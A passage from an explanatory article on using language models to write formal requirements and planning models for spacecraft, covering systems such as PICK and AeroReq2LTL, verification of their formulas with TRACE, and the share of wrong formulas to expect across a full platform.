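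Generated examples are more reliable, because a program can confirm that a formula accepts or rejects each run. The expert then only has to decide whether the spacecraft should be allowed to behave that way. PICK works this way. Examples chosen where drafts disagree still miss any error that all the drafts share. To find those errors, a team needs a second source as well as a second author. For example, one language model could write the domain model from the design documents, and another could write the constraints from the flight rules without seeing that domain model.

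### How close this is to real operations

Of these systems, AeroReq2LTL has come closest to spacecraft practice. Ma and colleagues tested it on requirements for production software that controls the orientation of satellites in low Earth orbit. They built the dictionary from eight earlier software packages and tested the system on a ninth, which helps a satellite find the Sun. The test was not part of a live mission.

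They then gave the 67 correct formulas to TRACE, a tool that checks them against recorded runs of the satellite's software. TRACE verified 63. For the other four, an engineer would have to find out whether the fault lay in the software, the formula or the tool.

Engineers used a language model to plan two of Perseverance's drives on Mars in December 2025, which is a different task from writing the planner's model or the flight rules. For video games, Balyo and colleagues describe a cautious division of labour in which a planning expert writes the domain model once and a language model translates the goal of each new test. They don't think language models can yet replace experts in writing domain models.

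Ma and colleagues say that a complete spacecraft platform often has more than 1,000 requirements. If AeroReq2LTL got 88 percent of them right, about 120 would have a wrong formula. Most of these would be valid LTL, so a syntax check would not find them.
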